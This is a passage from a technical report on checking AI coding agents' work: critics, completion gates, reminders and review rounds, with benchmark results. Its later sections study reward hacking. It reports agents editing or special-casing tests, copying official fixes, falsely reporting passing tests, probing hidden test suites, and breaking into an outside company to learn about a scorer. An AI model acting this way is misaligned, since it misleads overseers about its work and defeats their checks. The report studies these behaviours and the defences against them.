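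Using a different model as the reviewer helps most clearly when that model is better at finding faults. Olausson and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 repaired more programs when GPT-4 explained the errors. But the reviewer doesn't always have to be stronger or more expensive than the worker. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3.7-Plus as the critic for every worker, and it was cheaper than all but one of them. The two workers that were also Qwen models gained more than average from the critic on Terminal-Bench and less than average on SWE-bench Verified, so there is no clear sign that sharing a model family weakened the review. The study didn't test this directly by giving the same worker several different critics.

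**Access to the work.** The critic could find the faulty log pattern because it could run the pattern on a new log line. Access helps only if the checker can perceive the result. Claude can't hear, so the evaluator of the music program could confirm that a button worked but was less useful for judging how the music sounded. Access also doesn't guarantee a thorough check. The reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested could run code but still accepted most of the wrong patches.

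Zhang and colleagues told some critics to work from the task's requirements alone and others to also look at the worker's claims and assumptions. Those claims can show a critic where to look, but they can also draw its attention away from something the worker never considered. Neither approach was consistently better. The critic that worked from the requirements and had the full record of the worker's steps did best on Terminal-Bench and worst on SWE-bench Verified. The study used only about 30 tasks from each benchmark, so differences between the critics may be due to chance.

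### Errors that similar models share

A second checker adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. Suppose two checkers each miss half of all wrong programs. If their misses are independent, a quarter of the wrong programs get past both, but if they miss exactly the same ones, half still get through, as they would with one checker.

Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, tested several arrangements on 105 programming problems, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role:

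| Arrangement | Agents | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% |
| The worker reviews itself | 1 | 77% |
| One separate reviewer | 2 | 77% |
| Two independent reviewers | 3 | 75% |
| Three reviewers and one that combines their reviews | 5 | 82% |
| A reviewer and a critic of the review | 3 | 87% |

In this experiment, a fresh context alone did not improve results. Qiu and Gill attribute the failure of self-review to the same model making the same mistakes as writer and as critic. That can't be the whole explanation, because the best arrangement also used only that model. In that arrangement, the reviewer writes a review, the critic challenges it, and they go back and forth for up to five rounds. The worker edits the code only after they agree. This suggests that the model could recognise some of the faults, but only after another agent questioned its review. The sample is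 small, so the five-point gap between the top two arrangements amounts to about five problems.

Making agents agree can lead to what Qiu and Gill call false consensus. They also had the agents review 100 real pull requests and compared their comments with those of human reviewers. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the issues people raised and penalises unrelated comments. The reviewer and critic together scored 0.457, while a single reviewer scored 0.495. In one case, the critic raised a real bug, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic gave in. In another, the critic endorsed the reviewer's vague concerns and added one more. False consensus is risky because two agents that agree look like two independent confirmations.

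Qiu and Gill changed the instructions to require the critic either to agree, to disagree and cite code that contradicts the review, or to raise a concern it couldn't yet support. If it raised a concern, the reviewer had to find code that confirmed or refuted the suspected bug before keeping or dropping it. The score rose to 0.533 with the same two agents. The increase may overstate how much the instructions helped, because Qiu and Gill wrote them after studying failures on the same benchmark.

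The original method solved 75.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.6% without review, and used about 4.5 times as many tokens. In one task, clearing a chart in the plotting library matplotlib also erased settings that hid some of its labels. Without review, the worker tried to restore the settings after they were gone, and its patch failed the hidden tests. With review, the reviewer at first made the same mistake, but the critic noticed it. The worker then changed the code that erased the settings, and that patch passed.

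In another task, the discussion made the result worse. The task was to add one option to the table-writing function in Astropy, an astronomy library, and the worker solved it in 24 lines without review. In the run with review, the reviewer asked what would happen if someone used the related reading function separately, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the request. The worker added a new reading function and removed an existing setting, and the patch failed. Qiu and Gill suggest adding a critic that checks whether each proposed change is within the task's scope.

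## Where in the run to check

A harness can trigger a check before the worker starts, during the work, when the worker tries to finish, or after it hands the work over. In the broadest controlled comparison of these placements, Zhang and colleagues tested 17 designs, one at a time, against the same harness without the added checking.

Each of their seven workers attempted each task three times under each design. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, and hidden tests graded the results. They also wrote VisualBench, a set of 18 tasks that need human judgement, such as building a playable brick-breaking game or a sheet of cloth that the user can drag and tear. For each visual task, members of a company data team tried one result from the baseline and one from a design under test, without knowing which was which, and picked the better one or called a tie. Zhang did the work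 during an internship at Alibaba, which makes the critic and two of the workers, so the company has some interest in the outcome.

### Four places to intervene

The check can go in the initial instructions, as a paragraph in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the person's request) or in the request itself. The worker is told to run what it changed the way a user would, read the real output and fix anything wrong. It is also warned that rereading the code and spotting no problems isn't evidence that the code works.

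The harness repeats this advice during the work by inserting reminders between a tool's result and the next call to the model. A periodic reminder comes at every third call after the first edit, and an after-edit reminder follows each edit. Both stop after four. In baseline runs on Terminal-Bench, without reminders, the workers made a recognisable check after only 6% to 14% of their editing steps before they edited again or the run ended.

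A completion gate intercepts the worker when it tries to finish. In this study, the gate fires when the model's output contains no tool call. The harness sends one message and then accepts the worker's next attempt to stop. Zhang and colleagues tried four kinds of message:

- Inspect changes: reread every change and look for mistakes.
- Run and check: run the work as a user would and read the output.
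- Recheck before finishing: the same advice, worded as a request from the user.
- Reject completion: "An automated verification pass has determined this task is NOT complete."

No verification pass had run before that last message. The harness sends that message whether the work is right or wrong, so this gate in effect rejects everything once and then accepts everything.

A gate that fires only when the worker stops never checks a run that times out. The gate that rejected completion in the user's name fired in only 52% of Kimi-K2.7-Code's runs and 57% of DeepSeek V4-Pro's, compared with 80% to 90% for the other five workers. Two of the eight gate designs therefore also fire when 80% of the time limit has passed, which leaves some time for repairs.

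In independent review, a critic with a fresh context receives the task, the worker's changes and access to the environment where the work runs. It is instructed to first list the task's requirements, weighted from 1 to 3, including the point where a solution that looks right could still be wrong. It then tests each requirement by running the work, and calculates the expected answer itself instead of calling the worker's code. Finally, it returns a verdict with evidence for each item. The critic may write test scripts in a temporary folder but must not change the work. If it objects, the worker repairs the work, and the harness accepts the next version without another review.

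### Gains and costs

The baseline harness solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, averaged over the seven workers. The gains below are in percentage points, and the costs are multiples of the baseline's cost.

| Design | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Cost | Gain, SWE-bench Verified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94 |
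| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Early gate that asks for a recheck | +4.8 | 1.13 | +4.1 | 1.20 |
| Gates that reject completion | +2.1 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Review by a critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04 |

Review by a critic raised scores the most on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised them about as much as the gates that reject completion, at much lower cost. The four remaining gates, which prompt a recheck only when the worker stops, raised scores by 0.7 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench and changed them by −0.5 to +1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified.

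The rejecting gates are expensive because the worker keeps working at its full token price. After a rejection in the user's name, the typical worker took 12 to 19 more steps, compared with 4 to 6 after a request to inspect the changes. It also changed files in 86% to 96% of those runs, although much of the work must already have been right. The critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, costs about $0.30 per million input tokens, a sixth of the price of the Qwen workers. It sends work back only when it finds a problem.

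The costs on SWE-bench Verified look slightly too low. Reviewing and repairing finished work can only add to the cost of a run, so a ratio of 1.00 means the workers spent less before the review than in the baseline runs. The review can't have caused that saving, but chance or cheaper reuse of earlier computation might explain it. The true extra cost is probably above the 0% to 4% in the table.

Reminders cost little and may save money, since the workers produced 14% to 25% less output with them on Terminal-Bench and 7% to 10% less on SWE-bench Verified. The label on the message seemed to matter, but not consistently. Reminders sent after edits in the user's name raised the score by 5.4 points on Terminal-Bench and lowered it by 0.3 on SWE-bench Verified, while those marked as automated raised it by about 3.5 on both. Initial instructions worked better in the system prompt than in the user's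 request on both benchmarks.

Zhang and colleagues recommend a short instruction in the system prompt, reminders after edits, and a cheap critic at the end. They advise against asking the worker to recheck its own work when it finishes. But none of the 17 designs combines two of these methods, so the study can't show whether reminders still help when a critic reviews the work.

VisualBench scores are net preferences, the percentage of comparisons a design won minus the percentage it lost. The initial instruction and the reminder both scored −3.2, and an early request to recheck scored +2.7. The four versions of review scored between +13.2 and +23.8. Much of that lead comes from one worker, Qwen3.8-Max, which scored between +71 and +92 with a critic, while the other six averaged only about +4 to +13. Scores that high suggest that most of Qwen3.8-Max's baseline artifacts shared some obvious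 fault.

### Runs that a check saved or spoiled

The COBOL translation described earlier shows what a useful finding contains. The critic ran the original and the translation on the same transaction and compared the files they wrote. One was 103 bytes long and the other 102, because an unwanted minus sign had pushed the account balance past its ten-character field. The worker could repeat the test, and confirmed how the original behaved before changing the translation.

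More testing can also damage the work. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a server that accepts code through git and publishes two branches as web pages. Qwen3.7-Max, which had been told at the start to run its work, deleted the repository to prepare for another test. This also removed the hook, a script that published each new version. The model rebuilt both, but the final test failed.

Kimi-K2.7-Code failed the same task in a different way after an early gate prompted it to recheck. It tested the server by committing and pushing test text to both branches, then left that text in place, and the hidden test failed. In its baseline run, Kimi restored the required text after testing and passed.

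Both workers had followed the advice to test the server by using it as a user would, which changes the state of a live system. A harness can reduce this risk by running such checks on a copy of the work, or by saving the state beforehand and restoring it afterwards.

A check can also be too weak for the task. DeepSeek V4-Flash had to speed up a database query that took 4 minutes and 2 seconds. It received four reminders to run the query, but they didn't indicate how fast the query had to be. Its new query returned identical results in 0.76 seconds, and the model reported a 320-fold speedup and stopped. The hidden test allowed 5% more time than a reference solution, which took 0.61 seconds. The new query took 0.82 seconds in that test and failed. In the baseline run, the same model timed several candidates, chose one that took under half a second, and passed.

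One apparent success is weaker evidence that reminders help than it first seems. Qwen3.7-Max had to set up a web server. In the baseline run, it wrote a plan and stopped. In the run with reminders, it finished the server and checked it with live requests. But it was already writing configuration files when the first reminder arrived, so the two runs already differed before the reminder could have any effect.

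In another case, a critic correctly reported that a program's clean-up code didn't finish after the user cancelled its tasks, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before GLM-5.2 had completed a repair. A harness that ends with a review has to reserve time for repairs too.

### More rounds or more critics

A harness can extend a review in two ways. It can send each repaired version back to a critic, or have several critics examine the same version before the worker repairs anything. Zhang and colleagues compared these on Terminal-Bench:

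| Review | Tasks solved | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| Two critics | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
| Four critics | 65.8% | $0.62 |

In later rounds, the critic receives its earlier checklist and feedback, with instructions to derive the requirements again from the task, retest whatever failed and look for anything the repair broke. When several critics review one version, none sees the others' findings. If any critic objects, the worker receives all the objections together, and nobody reviews its repair.

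Critic fees were about $0.14 per trial with either four critics or four rounds. The worker cost more with four rounds ($0.63) than with four critics ($0.48) because it had to resume after each round that found a fault.

Each additional solved task cost more with extra review than with the first critic. Based on the cost ratios above, the first critic added roughly $0.05 to $0.09 per trial and 5.9 points, or about $0.90 to $1.60 per additional task solved. Going from one critic to four added $0.15 and 3.1 points, or nearly $5 per additional task. For four rounds, the figure is almost $9. Whether that is worth paying depends on the cost of an unsolved task, which for many teams is far more than $9 of a programmer's time.

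Letting any critic send work back catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. The reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested accepted 59% of wrong patches and 91% of right ones. If four such reviewers made independent errors, all four would accept only 12% of wrong patches, but they would also accept only 69% of right ones, sending the rest back for changes they didn't need. Copies of one model share many errors, so a panel of them would probably catch fewer faults and raise fewer false alarms than this.

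More review doesn't help every worker. A second round of review raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%. Kimi's drop is small enough that it could easily be chance, and so could the gaps between the four larger settings in the table.

The same money can also pay for several independent attempts, with a model choosing among them. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) took one attempt at each SWE-bench Verified task from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash pick one. The chosen patches solved 78.2% of tasks, while the three models averaged 76.1% on their own and the best of them solved 76.8%. At least one of the three attempts was right on 84.4% of tasks, so choosing achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over the average. Unlike repair, choosing can't solve a task when every attempt is wrong.

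### What the critic should see

The previous section described critics that saw either the worker's changes alone or the full record of its steps as well. Their results, in percentage points, were:

| Critic's instructions and benchmark | Task and changes only | With the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Task alone, Terminal-Bench | +6.9 | +9.5 |
| Task and claims, Terminal-Bench | +5.9 | +8.4 |
| Task alone, SWE-bench Verified | +6.6 | +3.9 |
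| Task and claims, SWE-bench Verified | +5.1 | +6.1 |
| Task and claims, VisualBench | +21.2 | +13.2 |
| The same, with required viewing | +23.8 | +21.6 |

The +5.9 isn't quite comparable with the other Terminal-Bench gains, because Zhang and colleagues measured it against a separate baseline of 56.8%. That design solved 62.7% of tasks, so its gain over the common baseline of 55.1% would be 7.6 points, and the benefit of adding the record would fall from 2.5 points to 0.8.

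The record helped more on Terminal-Bench, possibly because many of its tasks involve starting services or changing settings outside the project's files, which a list of file changes doesn't show. The list does show nearly all of a patch for SWE-bench Verified.

Required viewing means the critic must open the finished page or video, operate it if it is interactive, and cite what it saw. For anything that should move by itself, the critic compares screenshots from two moments, because a frozen animation can look perfect in a single screenshot. Required viewing helped most when the critic also had the worker's record, perhaps because it stopped the critic from relying on the worker's account.

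*VeriHarness* (2026) offers some support for keeping investigations in separate contexts. Its harness uses one agent to settle claims on which several attempts disagree, and another to challenge claims on which they agree. Putting both investigations into a single context lowered the score on all five benchmarks tested.

How well a checker works depends on its tools and instructions, as well as the information it receives. *Veritas* (2026) used one model in several ordinary agent harnesses to write verifiers for agent tasks. On an agreement scale where 0 means chance, the verifiers scored from −0.04 to 0.39 on Terminal-Bench, depending on the harness. Zhang and colleagues used one critic model with one family of prompts, so another team's critic could do much better or worse even if it runs at the same point in the work.

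### How much weight the figures can bear

Zhang and colleagues describe a set of 31 Terminal-Bench tasks, but fewer seem to have counted toward the results, judging by the published differences. Most workers' figures move in steps of about 1.19 points, which is one run in 84, or 28 tasks with three runs each. Qwen3.8-Max's figures move in steps of 1.33 points, which fits 25 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the steps fit 29 tasks.

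A gain of 3.6 points for a single worker is weak evidence of a real improvement, because it is smaller than the standard error of the difference. With 84 runs on each side and accuracy near 55%, that standard error is √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 84), or 7.7 points, if every run is independent. Both sides attempted the same tasks, which removes some of the noise. If, for example, a third of the tasks always succeed, a third always fail and the rest succeed half the time, the standard error is about 4.5 points.

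Averages over seven workers are steadier, with a standard error of about 1.7 to 2.9 points under the same assumptions. The critics' gains on Terminal-Bench are much larger than that error. The 3.5-point difference between the best critic and the best gate is much less certain, especially since each was the top scorer among several designs and probably owed part of its score to luck.

Nearly all the designs also share a baseline, so if a worker's baseline runs were unlucky, every design looks good for that worker. Qwen3.8-Max gained between 4.0 and 13.3 points on Terminal-Bench under all 17 designs, including one that only added a paragraph to the request. Every design may have helped this model, but unlucky baseline runs would produce the same pattern. Comparisons between designs don't have this problem, so the study is better evidence for how they rank than for the size of any gain.

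Even the order depends partly on one worker, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which gained 13.8 to 20.7 points with a critic on SWE-bench Verified. Without Kimi, the average gain is 1.9 to 4.8 points from review and 4.8 to 6.7 points from rejecting completion. For the other six workers, the blunt rejection message therefore improved accuracy on average at least as much as the critic did. The main argument for the critic on that benchmark is its lower price.

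The choice of tasks probably enlarged the gains too. Four of the seven workers first attempted all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, and Zhang and colleagues used their pass rates to choose a balanced mix of tasks that the workers usually solved, sometimes solved and usually failed. They also adjusted the SWE-bench set after seeing baseline results, to include tasks with room for improvement. This is a sensible way to make a small set informative, but a team whose agent already solves most of its tasks should expect smaller gains. If the runs used to choose the tasks also counted as the baseline, some tasks would have entered the set because workers failed them by chance, and those results would have improved on a second attempt anyway.

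No model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google served as a worker. Models differ in how much they test unprompted and how they respond to criticism, so more experiments are needed to tell whether the results apply to other models.

### Gates that return test results

All eight gates asked the worker to judge its own work again. None ran a test suite and returned the failures, which a stop hook with a script can do. The advice to avoid completion gates therefore applies to requests for self-checking and may not apply to gates that bring in outside evidence. Because self-review is weak, there is reason to expect the two kinds to behave differently.

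*Done, But Still Working* (2026) suggests why more self-checking often adds little. It tested Qwen3.6-27B in a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent. In 60% of runs, one of the model's own tests passed. The model then ran 18 more commands on average, mostly further tests and clean-up, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In at least 80% of them, it submitted the patch it already had when the test passed. Asking it to recheck would often just add more commands that leave the patch unchanged.

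In a direct experiment on returning test results to the worker, *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) found no detectable effect of feedback but had too little data to rule one out. Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet had up to four rounds to fix each of 55 issues from SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark. After a failure, the next round started with no information, with the previous patch, or with that patch and the names of the tests that still failed. Across these conditions, Sonnet solved 71% to 75% of the issues and Haiku 29% to 38%. Every condition had a reliable gate, since work stopped when the target tests passed, so the experiment varied only what the worker learned from a failure.

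### Repairs and breakages

Any review that leads to changes can repair wrong work or break right work. Let *p* be the share of work that is right before the review, *a* the share of wrong work that the review turns right, and *b* the share of right work that it turns wrong:

```
net gain        = (1 − p)a − pb
break-even at p = a / (a + b)
```

*Reinforced Agent* (2026) measured both effects for reviewers that comment on an agent's tool calls. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the reviewer, feedback corrected 36.8% of the worker's errors and introduced new errors at a rate of 11.7%. If that rate is a share of the calls that were right, the review fixes as many calls as it spoils when the worker is right 76% of the time. It would raise accuracy by 10 points for a worker that is right 55% of the time and lower it by nearly 7 for one that is right 90% of the time. The test used old models and single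 calls instead of whole tasks, but the arithmetic applies to any critic. As workers improve, a critic has to introduce errors into a smaller share of their correct work to remain useful.

This may help explain why some experiments found less benefit than Zhang and colleagues did. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) added a verifier to a harness with GPT-5.4-mini as the worker. On SWE-bench Verified, accuracy rose only from 73.0% to 73.2%, while the average number of agent calls rose from 1.1 to 2.3. The scores are consistent with the full set of 500 tasks, which would make this a larger test than the one with 29, though on a single model. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop programs, the verifier raised accuracy from 44.4% to 52.8%. Those scores are consistent with a set of 36 tasks, which would make the gain about three tasks.

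Qiu and Gill's single reviewer ran on the same model as the worker and did not improve results on short programming problems. The critic in Zhang and colleagues' study was always a different model from the worker and was instructed to run the work on new cases. These differences could explain its better result, but no experiment here tests them separately.

The clearest disagreement comes from Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026), in *Vestrum*. They built a program that reads the logs of failed runs, proposes changes to a harness and keeps those that improve results on a few development tasks. Every self-check it kept acted early, before the worker committed to an intermediate result, and none re-examined every finished answer.

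On AMA-Bench, which asks questions about long records of agents' actions, a check of every final answer rewrote 82 of 120, repairing five and breaking nine. On LoCoMo, which asks about long conversations, a similar check improved two answers and made six worse, in three cases by replacing a correct answer with a statement that the material couldn't confirm it. An auditor that handled only questions about counts and states, and was told to keep the draft unless the record contradicted it, repaired six answers and broke four. Narrowing the reviewer's job seems to have reduced *b*.

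The coding result is closer to Zhang and colleagues' question. With Claude Sonnet 5 on Terminal-Bench, a separate reviewer that checked finished work found real bugs, but fixing them made no failed hidden check pass, and the run cost 2.1 times the baseline. An auditor that ran its own adversarial cases clearly helped on one task, but over six tasks its effect was within the noise and it used 3.2 times the tokens. Parashar and colleagues generally required a change to pass checks that Claude Code failed in every run, without losing checks elsewhere, at under 1.5 times the cost. A reviewer that made occasional successes more frequent could fail to meet that requirement and still raise average accuracy.

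The evidence for early checks is strongest on the memory benchmarks. On AMA-Bench, the harness compared each note with its source as the worker wrote it, and repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined in development. A wrong note can spoil every later answer that depends on it, so one early repair can replace several late ones. On LoCoMo, turning off the early checks in the finished harness lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 73.2%. The same change lowered the score from 70.8 to 64.1 on part of UltraHorizon, where an agent has to discover the rules of an unfamiliar environment.

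For coding, the early check was an edit gate. Before first changing an existing program, the worker had to write down a property that the repair must preserve and a script to test it. The harness with this gate passed 70.3% of the hidden checks on eight difficult Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 63.7% for plain Claude Code, at 1.03 times the cost. But the harness also included written repair procedures. In development, the worker had already written both items because of these procedures, so the gate had no edits to block. The procedures may therefore explain more of the gain than the gate does.

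## Protecting the check from the worker

A loop that repeats until a check passes will stop at any pass, including one the worker got by defeating the check. The worker may change the tests to suit its code, or write code that gives the expected answers only for the inputs in the tests. It may also find and copy an existing solution instead of working one out. Checkers miss honest mistakes too, but how often a checker misses them doesn't predict how well it will catch a worker that tries to defeat the check.

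Retrying raises the chance that even a rare exploit will get past the check. Suppose each attempt at a hard task has a 2% chance of solving it and a 5% chance of passing the check by one of these routes, and the checker rejects everything else. Then only 2/(2 + 5), or 29%, of accepted results are right. If the task is impossible and the exploit rate is still 5%, every accepted result is wrong, and the chance of getting one within 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

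A worker can also go far outside its task to learn about the check. During a July 2026 evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scorer.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

It usually takes judgement to tell whether a worker earned its pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes that need by using tests that contradict the task's description. A one-off task changes one expected value, so a test that required f(2) to equal 4 might now require 5. In a conflicting task, the tests require both values. The instructions tell the worker to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any pass is a violation and the ideal score is zero.

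They built 349 tasks of each type from SWE-bench Verified and 103 of each from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. For the SWE-bench tasks, they discarded a changed test if either the original correct patch or an empty patch passed it. The worker could edit the test files and submit up to ten times, and the harness reported the failures after each submission.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. Allowing repeated submissions raised the average cheating rate on these tasks from 33% to 38%, and the honest pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

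In some of the SWE-bench tasks, the benchmark's own change also broke the test file, for example by stopping it from compiling. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones for this reason. A worker that repairs such a file disobeys the instruction, but it may only be trying to get the tests to run.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested newer models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), compared with 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5. All these passes were on one-off tasks and came from code that treated the altered test's input as a special case. The harness and prompt differed from those used for GPT-5's 2.9%, so the figures don't show a trend between generations.

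Workers sometimes cheat before any honest attempt has failed. In Ghosh's main study, 16 of the 55 cheats were in the first version of the code, written before the worker had run any test. The number of consecutive failures didn't distinguish runs that ended in cheating from the others. A tighter cap on attempts would therefore have prevented few of the cheats.

### Answers that were already there

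A benchmark built from a real project can leave the official fix in the project's version history. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used model judges to look for this and other violations in passing runs. They counted a violation only with evidence of how the worker got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this bore on the grade. On SWE-bench Pro, they found:

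| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The comparison covers only tasks that the models passed, so if a model stops copying and then fails a task, that task is no longer counted. This explains little of Fable 5.1's improvement, since Fable 5 had violations on 67% of the same 36 tasks. But access to the version history and the internet differed between sets of runs, which Luo and colleagues say may also have contributed to the falls in violations.

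*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found similar rates for the two newest models in that table. Its software tasks, too, left the official fix in the version history, and Fable 5.1 searched for it in 10% of tasks and Astra in none. Across nine agents, the rate ranged from 0% to 68%. Astra's low rate in software didn't carry over to mathematical research, where it cheated in 90% of runs. The opportunity there was a planted proof. Averaged over all ten categories, the agents' rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

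The harness also affected these rates. Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 42% over nine categories in its maker's harness and 97% in a general-purpose one. But most of the other five models tested this way changed much less.

Removing the answer may not stop the worker from searching for it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 tasks with no internet access and no later versions of the code. Nearly every model still looked for the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks. Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, had found more cheating on tasks whose original versions were easier. But the two studies measured different behaviour, and a worker may need to understand a program before it can make the program satisfy a contradictory test.

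Cheating that changes the final score can be much rarer than cheating overall. *OWE-Bench* (2026) gave a trial zero if intentional cheating affected the graded work, and this rule changed the scores of only eight of 2,912 trials. Other trials with cheating had already scored zero.

A team running its own loop may want the worker to copy an existing fix. Copying becomes a problem when the result is meant to measure the worker's ability, or when the copied code doesn't suit the current version of the project.

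### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026) met this problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected a higher cheating rate than for any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The result depended on how it counted those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
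|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably, and discarding the runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

Suppose a worker attempts ten long tasks, solves two, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if those runs are discarded and 70% if cheating counts as success. METR usually counts cheating as failure. This may understate the worker's ability, because it might have solved some of the five honestly, but it doesn't give credit for tasks the worker didn't solve. A team that reports how many tasks its loop completes faces the same choice, and should also report the number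 of cheating runs.

### What each defence covers

| Defence | Failure it addresses | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the worker can't write to | Changed or deleted tests | Code written for the test inputs |
| A rerun by the harness in a clean copy | False reports of a pass, or a pass that depends on the worker's environment | Code written for the test inputs |
| Held-out tests | Code written for the visible tests | Faults on inputs that neither set covers |
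| A report of every changed test file | Test changes that nobody noticed | Changes that the reader wrongly approves |
| A way to say that the task is impossible | Cheating when no honest pass exists | Workers that don't recognise an impossible task |
| An environment without the answer | Copied solutions | Copies the team overlooked |

**Protected tests.** When Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only and restored the originals before scoring, workers could no longer pass by editing the tests. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly that way. Protection has to cover everything that determines the result, including test data, pass thresholds and the definition of the test command.

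Blocking all test changes also blocks legitimate ones. If a team decides that search results should no longer include archived documents, a test that expects to find one has to change, and a worker that can't change it has no correct way to finish. Kenny handles this by dividing files into three groups. The loop can edit ordinary code freely. It can propose changes to a second group, with evidence, but a person decides on them, so some runs have to wait. It can't touch the files that define the measure, such as the approved requests and the scoring rules. The loop may add a check for a failure it has encountered, but it may not weaken an existing check, or change a feature and that feature's measure in the same round.

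After the worker stops, the harness copies its changes into a fresh environment, restores the protected tests and runs them itself. The result doesn't depend on the worker's report or on anything the worker installed or left running. In 5 of 40 runs in a later experiment by Ghosh, Sonnet 5.5 wrote a report saying the tests had passed when it hadn't yet run them. It corrected all five reports before finishing, but if a run had ended before the correction, the false report would have remained.

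A rerun takes extra time, and it can reject correct work if the worker needed a software package that the clean copy lacks. It also doesn't catch code that special-cases the tests. All 46 baseline passes on Ghosh's impossible tasks came from running the visible tests in a fresh container.

Comparing the test files before and after a run takes little work, but it misses temporary changes. Ghosh found three runs in which Sonnet disabled the impossible test, ran the rest and then restored the file. Only the record of individual tool calls showed these changes, which may have been ordinary debugging. To catch temporary changes, a harness can store a fingerprint of each test file after every command and list all the changes in its report. Someone still has to read the list, and if most of the changes are legitimate, they may stop reading it closely.

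**Removing the answer.** Blocking the route one worker used to reach protected material can leave other routes open. In one task that Luo and colleagues repaired, they blocked access through the version history, and repeating the recorded commands no longer retrieved the material. But another copy remained in the environment, and one of seven fresh attempts read it. After they removed that copy, no worker in the next set of runs reached the material. A repair therefore needs both a replay of the old run and new runs by agents that are free to search. Blocking the internet also blocks documentation and packages that honest work may need.

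### Held-out tests and repeated feedback

Held-out tests check the same requirements as the visible tests but on inputs the worker hasn't seen. If code fails on a share *q* of inputs, *n* random held-out tests all miss the fault with probability (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. Ten tests have a 0.1% chance of missing a fault that affects half of all unseen inputs, but a 99% chance of missing a special case that makes the code fail on one input in a thousand.

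Model judges detected cheating better than held-out tests did on EvilGenie, another benchmark of cheating, according to a result cited in *SpecBench* (2026). This may be partly because a reader of the code can notice a special case without knowing which input would expose it. Ghosh's judge caught all 55 cheats and flagged only five of 202 honest passes, while fixed rules caught 27 of the cheats. Those cheats were in single functions, however. The older judges that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86% to 89% of cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

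Hiding all the tests reduced successful cheating on the impossible SWE-bench tasks to nearly zero, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks. Without tests, a worker has to guess details that the description leaves out, such as the function name in the pylint task. Showing the worker some tests and holding back others avoids part of this loss but requires writing a second set.

The second set stays hidden only if the loop reveals little about it. A bare pass or fail gives the worker at most one bit of information per round, so ten rounds reveal at most ten bits. Separate results for 50 tests can reveal up to 50 bits in a single round, and an error message that prints the expected value may reveal the test itself. A worker may also seek this information deliberately. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol use intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite.

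One remedy is to give the worker detailed feedback only on the visible tests and run the held-out tests once, after the loop has finished. If the code fails, a person can investigate. Sending the failed tests back to the worker would help it repair the code, but the worker would then have seen those tests, so the team would need new ones for the next check.

### Asking for honest work

Instructions are much cheaper than new tests. On 60 one-off tasks, Ghosh added one sentence to Sonnet 5.5's instructions and counted the cheats:

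| Added sentence | Cheats in 60 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the session | 8 |
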